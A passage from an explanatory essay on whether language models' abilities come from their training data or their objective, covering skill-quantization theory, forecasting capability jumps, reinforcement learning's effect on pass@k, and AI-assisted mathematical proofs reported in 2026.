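Real text fits the theory less neatly. In the Pythia models, the loss on a few tokens dropped sharply at one size, but on most tokens it fell over several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that this is because predicting most tokens depends on several skills, though they say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also tried to find the skills by grouping predictions that would change a small model's weights in similar ways. Ranked from largest to smallest,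 the groups shrank as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with the 1.08 that the scaling law implies, but the method was too imprecise to rule out either figure.

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the theory with a model in which networks learn skills gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the original theory predicts the effect of model size accurately but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls during training.

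The order in which models learn skills can't depend only on how often each skill is needed in training. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments, every star graph required the same backward search, and the models still didn't learn it. Michaud and colleagues concede that some skills may depend on others, so a model might have to learn a rarer skill before a common one.

### Forecasting a jump

If frequency determines the order in which models learn skills, developers could forecast when an ability will appear by estimating how often it helps predict the training text. Suppose a skill takes 1,000 examples to learn and helps predict one token in a million. A model will then need a billion tokens to learn it, or 100 million if developers make such examples ten times as common. Nobody has yet shown that this works for large language models, partly because it is hard to tell which tokens a given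 skill helps predict.

A newer approach is to look inside a model during training for the parts that an ability requires. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) did this for in-context copying, using 30 two-layer transformers trained with identical settings but different seeds on an artificial language with repeated passages. All of them suddenly learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. In every run, the head that records the previous token, which induction heads depend on, formed first. It gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of the training. The ordinary training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, when the jump was already under way.

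Howe then fixed his forecasting rule in advance and applied it to new runs. The rule gave a 300-step window for each jump, and the jump fell within it in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs with a different language. The warning time depended on the training settings, and halving the learning rate more than doubled it. A proportional rule worked better, because the jump typically came at about 1.19 times the step at which the earlier head formed. If that head formed at step 5,000, the rule would put the jump near step 5,950.

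Such a forecast can be wrong. Howe designed a language in which knowing the previous token is useful even if the model never learns to copy. In ten runs where copying could not develop, the early head formed anyway, and the forecast wrongly predicted copying every time. Requiring a slight improvement in copying as well eliminated all ten errors. The experiment used tiny models and an ability whose parts researchers already understand, whereas nobody knows which parts to look for in abilities such as planning a story or proving a theorem.

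### What moves a jump

Howe also trained ten models on his original language with the repeated passages removed, and none learned to copy. Five models with only one layer also failed to learn it; induction heads need at least two. As in Chan and colleagues' experiments, the objective was not enough without suitable data and a suitable architecture.

A task that seems to require a different training objective may only require more training or a larger model. Word in Context is a test that asks whether a word, such as "outfitter", has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when it had one example in its prompt. According to Wei and colleagues, GPT-3's developers suggested that next-token prediction or the architecture might be to blame, and proposed training a model that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM, which also predicted text from left to right, later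 did better than chance with 540 billion parameters.

Training data and objectives can also change the model size at which an ability appears. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM did better than chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks at which GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA, both more than twice its size, had failed. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM's additional code and multilingual text, and its splitting of numbers into digits, may have helped, but nobody had tested these factors separately. Du and colleagues note that Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat the largest GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more and better-filtered text. Wei and colleagues also describe a model that gained several emergent abilities from a short extra stage of training with a different objective, restoring missing text.

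Models trained on the same data with the same objective can learn different rules because their random seeds differ. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to turn statements into questions. From "The unicorn that can sing does move", a model that follows English grammar should produce "Does the unicorn that can sing move?" A model that just moves the first auxiliary verb to the front would begin with "Can". The example questions fitted both rules, so the team varied the share of the other training sentences that favoured the correct one. At 10%, average accuracy jumped from near zero to about 80%. But even at 100%, some of the 80 runs learned the wrong rule.

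The predictive explanation leads us to expect new abilities in larger models. Supporters of the cultural explanation can answer that a larger model has room for rarer material from the text. The quantization model fits both explanations, since a quantum may be a fact the language model looks up or a method it applies. A jump in ability therefore shows when a model learned something, but researchers can only tell whether the data or the objective made the difference by changing each separately.

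## Reinforcement learning and the mathematical proofs of 2026

After pretraining, developers of nearly every leading model switch to reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for solving problems whose answers a computer can check. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this method as central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. A correct attempt earns a reward even if nobody has ever written anything like it, so a model could in principle learn something that was in no text. Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether this happens. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, which gave both sides much better evidence.

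### Learning from right and wrong answers

The verifier that scores each attempt may compare the final number with a known answer, run the model's code on a set of tests or check a proof, and it usually gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe how a widely used algorithm, GRPO, turns these scores into training. The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, and the software gives each attempt an advantage:

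advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to each attempt's advantage. Pretraining always makes the text a model reads more likely, whereas here the model trains on its own text and the reward determines whether that text becomes more or less likely.

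If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A program that learns Go by playing against itself can start from random moves, because one side wins every game. A language model with random weights would never write a correct proof, so it needs pretraining to have any successes to learn from.

Many versions of the method also penalise a model for moving away from its base model. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, write this objective as the average, over the model's attempts, of

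R(y) − (1/β) × log(π(y)/q(y))

where R(y) is the reward for attempt y, q(y) is the probability that the base model gives it, π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives it, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. For a single problem, the best possible solution is

π(y) = q(y) × e^(βR(y)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, a perfect learner multiplies the probability of every correct attempt by the same factor, e^β, and rescales.

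If the factor is 1,000 and the base model succeeds 1% of the time, the trained model succeeds 91% of the time. If the base model succeeds once in a million attempts, the trained model succeeds only once in a thousand. A perfect learner would make every correct solution more likely. Real training samples only a few attempts at each problem, so it can miss rare correct solutions and make them even rarer.

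### One attempt or a hundred

To find out whether training has added solutions or only made existing ones more frequent, researchers give the base model many attempts. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

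On a test with one easy problem and one hard one, a base model might solve the easy problem 30% of the time and the hard one 1% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it might solve the easy problem 90% of the time and never solve the hard one.

| Attempts | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 45% |
| 3 | 34% | 50% |
| 10 | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 82% | 50% |

The trained model looks three times as good when each model gets one attempt, but with 100 attempts the base model is far ahead because it can still solve the hard problem.

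Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate run, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell steadily.

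Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model had reached the right answers by luck, which is possible with so many attempts. They read its working on the hardest school math problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25. The results were similar in programming, where guessing is even less likely to succeed because the code has to pass every test. The team also tested whether the trained model fell behind because reinforcement learning had made its answers less varied. They raised its temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, and it still fell behind.

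Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning comes from the base model and can't exceed it. As further evidence, they report that the base model gave high probabilities to solutions written by a trained model, although they checked this on only two problems. Their claim applies to realistic numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. With unlimited attempts, any model could write any proof, because a language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability.

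A small model did get past the limit after its developers trained it, with the ordinary next-token loss, on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. It beat its base model at every number of attempts that Yue and colleagues tested. In that comparison, the model could solve more problems after training on new data, but not after training with a new objective.

### Training for longer

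Mingjie Liu and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion with ProRL (2025), a method for running reinforcement learning much longer and on more kinds of problem. They reported tasks that the trained model could solve and the base model could not, however many attempts they gave it. In their view, base models match the trained ones only in fields where pretraining has already made them strong, such as mathematics.

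ProRL also periodically replaces the base model in the penalty with the latest version of the model being trained, which should allow much larger changes. In the earlier example, a solution with a probability of one in a million rose to one in a thousand. If the penalty is then measured from that model, the same factor of 1,000 raises the probability to about 50%. The model still has to find the solution at least once during training.

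Wu and colleagues tested the models that came out of ProRL on 3,404 questions, with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each. These are the results for the later of the two versions:

| | ProRL model solves it | ProRL model doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Base model solves it | 2,388 | 175 |
| Base model doesn't | 48 | 793 |

Liu and colleagues were right that reinforcement learning can bring new questions within reach. As they would expect, 39 of the 48 questions the model gained were outside mathematics. But it lost more than three times as many.

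Luck could account for some of the changes. If the base model solves a question once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 66% chance of failing all 4,096 attempts, so some of the 48 gains may be questions it could already solve. Some of the 175 losses may also be due to luck. But two tests of one unchanged model should produce about as many gains as losses, so luck doesn't explain why losses were so much more common.

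Reinforcement learning looks much more effective when each model gets only one attempt. On a hard set of graph-colouring puzzles, the base model solved 12% on a single attempt and a ProRL model solved 96%, but both solved all of them when given 2,048 attempts. If having an ability means doing a task reliably, training gave the model this ability. Pass@k instead measures whether the base model could already produce a solution. Reliability matters to someone who wants puzzles solved, but the two explanations differ over where the solutions came from.

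Wu and colleagues also trained two versions of one base model on problems from the same collection, one to predict worked solutions and the other by reinforcement. On Minerva, the reinforcement version scored higher with one attempt (40.8% to 36.0%), but the prediction version scored higher with 256 attempts (66.9% to 55.2%). Across six tests, reinforcement reduced the number of questions the model could solve on four, while prediction reduced it on none.

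*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that such losses occur on problems the base model solves only occasionally, because the trained model settles on one way of answering and abandons others that sometimes worked. The paper proposes a remedy that preserves those solutions, but doesn't claim that the remedy finds new ones. The remedy suggests that the losses come partly from a fault in current algorithms.

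### Checking and backtracking

A correct answer is useful for training only if the way the model reached it will work again. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) studied this with Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers trained two models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2, with the same reinforcement learning. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen ended at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

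The researchers looked for four habits in the models' reasoning: checking a result, backtracking from a failed approach, setting a subgoal, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four before reinforcement learning, while Llama rarely showed any. Training can only strengthen habits that appear in successful attempts, so it had little to strengthen in Llama.

To test this explanation, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions, written by Claude, that displayed the habits. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama did as well as Qwen, even when all the example solutions were wrong. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text didn't help, so the improvement didn't come from longer answers alone.

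In this experiment, the examples supplied ways of working and the reward taught the model when those ways led to the right answer, two things that reinforcement learning usually mixes. Llama also reached Qwen's level after continued pretraining on mathematical web text that had been selected and processed to emphasise the habits. So the habits can come from ordinary prediction of what people have written, as we would expect from both explanations. If the cultural explanation is right, they are part of what mathematicians pass on when they write down how they solved something.

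Reinforcement learning also changed the habits. When Llama started with all four, training strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two. Qwen at first wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later tried one combination after another without comment. These results come from one game and two small models, and another task might well reward working backwards.

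Cai and colleagues used a similar approach to help models with problems they couldn't solve at all. In each of three rounds, they sampled up to 256 attempts at every training problem from a student model. They chose ten problems that the student solved only after many attempts and ten that it never solved. A teacher model wrote solutions to these 20 problems, the student learned to predict the solutions, and ordinary reinforcement learning followed.

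They tried this on five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Averaged over three mathematics tests, it raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by half a point. A model can therefore get past its base model's limit after seeing very few solutions to hard problems. But another model wrote those solutions, so the result is better evidence that data matters than of what a model can discover from rewards.

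### From reliable steps to long proofs

Reinforcement learning could lead to discoveries even if it mostly makes existing solutions more reliable. In long proofs, small gains on each step multiply, as they do when every token of an answer must be right. A base model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time will complete a proof about once in a million attempts (0.5²⁰). If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, without teaching the model any new kind of step, it will complete the proof 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The base model would almost certainly fail in 1,000 attempts, so the proof would count as a new ability under pass@k, even though the base model could already do each step.

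A verifier can help even more after training. Suppose each of the 20 steps is a separate lemma, a small result used in a larger proof, and the model has only a 1% chance of proving each. If software can check the lemmas one at a time, the model needs about 100 attempts at each on average, or 2,000 in all. If the software can check only the finished proof, the model needs about 10⁴⁰ attempts.

This calculation assumes that someone has already chosen the right 20 lemmas. In research mathematics, choosing them may be the hardest part, and often requires an idea that nobody has had before.

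### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every zero of the zeta function, apart from a regular series of exceptions, lies on a single straight line. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he published 17 million lines of Lean rather than an ordinary paper. A computer can check every step of an argument written in Lean.

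The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct. Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, and it already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches this statement, and several independent programs checked the proof. Two of those programs come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, also written with Claude. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that both versions passed all his checks.

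Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis before, so no training text can have contained the proof. Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, had shown other mathematicians a draft of a rival proof of more than 900 pages, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as a distinct approach that is far from ready. The Riemann proof is therefore a clear case of "beyond the objective" in the strongest sense, a result found nowhere in the training data. It is less clear how much of the result came from Claude.

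#### What Claude contributed

In the announcement Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he planned to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting, and guided the work to the right comparable situation. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The work took about six weeks, and the timeline begins with a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October.

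Alpöge describes one of Claude's suggestions. The proof builds on an argument that Sergei Stepanov devised in the twentieth century for an easier version of the hypothesis, in which objects more like polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method counts points by finding a function that is zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a fivefold zero at every point we want to count, there can be at most 20 points. The number of repeats is called the multiplicity, and a higher multiplicity gives a tighter limit.

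Mathematicians usually produce these repeated zeros by making a function's derivatives zero as well, but whole numbers have no derivatives. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in theta lifts, an established technique that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a chain would take the place of one repeat. For a sum over the primes and their powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand lifts. Alpöge expects this to astonish other mathematicians.

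Theta lifts and Stepanov's argument were both already in the literature. Using such a long chain of lifts to replace multiplicity was apparently new, and mathematicians prize such combinations. Williams quotes Terence Tao, who said in March that a proof of the hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. Williams adds that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contains ideas useful elsewhere.

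### Results with less human guidance

An experienced number theorist directed the work on the Riemann hypothesis, so his choices may have been essential. An earlier result on the same problem involved much less expert help. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but made progress towards it. Mathematicians had previously proved that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros lie on Riemann's line. Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%, drawing on decades of earlier research.

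The software company MindStudio says that the person prompting Claude was not a mathematician and mostly told it to keep going. By its account, the system ran 60 copies of Claude, which carried out about 2,400 commands, and roughly 650 approaches failed before one worked. These figures are second-hand, and MindStudio confuses the bound with another, so they may not be exact. If they are roughly right, the system had much of the persistence that Zahavy's account of great scientists seems to require, but part of it came from the person and the software around the model.

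Claude had set out to prove something else when it did this work. According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said the work showed AI doing interesting research and not only solving the specific problems people give it.

Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, used a ChatGPT subscription to prove a conjecture that leading mathematicians had failed to prove. The model used a method that no person had thought of. Price is very unlikely to have supplied the idea, so this proof is better evidence of a model's own inventiveness than the Riemann proof, although the conjecture was far less important.

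Human work may still have contributed less visibly, since a short final run can follow years of published partial results. In September, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, in 88 hours. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) describes the human research that preceded the solution and the resulting argument about what counts as an AI discovery.

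### Old mathematics and a new proof

These proofs are hard to reconcile with the strong cultural claim that models only transmit what people wrote, because a system that only retrieves text can't produce a proof nobody has written. Shalizi could reply that the model was still smoothing over known arguments. But if smoothing can produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, describing what models do as smoothing no longer implies a limit on what they can do.

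Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argued that large models can't form new ideas and revise them when the evidence contradicts them. The system that MindStudio describes did something like this when it dropped hundreds of failed approaches. But their argument was about models as summaries of text, and this system also had copies working together, tools for running programs and a way to test its ideas. Its success is therefore weaker evidence of what the model had learned from text alone.

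The weaker claim about data is much better supported. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof includes a census of the published results that the proof uses, and Claude could hardly have suggested a chain of theta lifts without having learned what those are. Reinforcement learning can't have supplied all this knowledge. A reward of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit, so a million attempts provide at most a million bits. By Branwen's estimate of 0.7 bits per character, that is about the information in three novels, while pretraining uses trillions of tokens. A few bits can still be very valuable if they indicate which of a model's methods work.

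Researchers could find out how much the proofs depended on particular texts by training a model without those texts, as Marosi and Antal did with replies to check. If a model that had never read about Stepanov's argument reinvented it while working out a proof, even the weak claim would need qualifying. Only the developers of models this large could afford the experiment.

It is also uncertain how much reinforcement learning contributed, because outsiders don't know in detail how Anthropic or OpenAI trained these models. If the findings of Yue and Wu and their colleagues hold at this scale, the base models could already take most of the individual steps, and reinforcement learning made those steps reliable enough to combine. But the models in those studies had at most 32 billion parameters, and the gains from ProRL suggest that longer training on more varied problems can do more than that.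 The most direct test would be to give a leading base model the same tools, the same verifier and the same number of attempts as its trained version. If the base model also reached 67.2%, that would mean reinforcement learning had mainly saved time.

If models owe their inventiveness mainly to what they learned from text, they should make discoveries wherever people have written a great deal, including in history and law. If they owe it mainly to rewards, they should make discoveries mainly where a computer can check the answer. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Williams raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The great results of 2026 have come largely from mathematics and computer science, but these are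 also the fields where people can quickly agree that a discovery is correct. Historians might take years to judge a new interpretation of the French Revolution.
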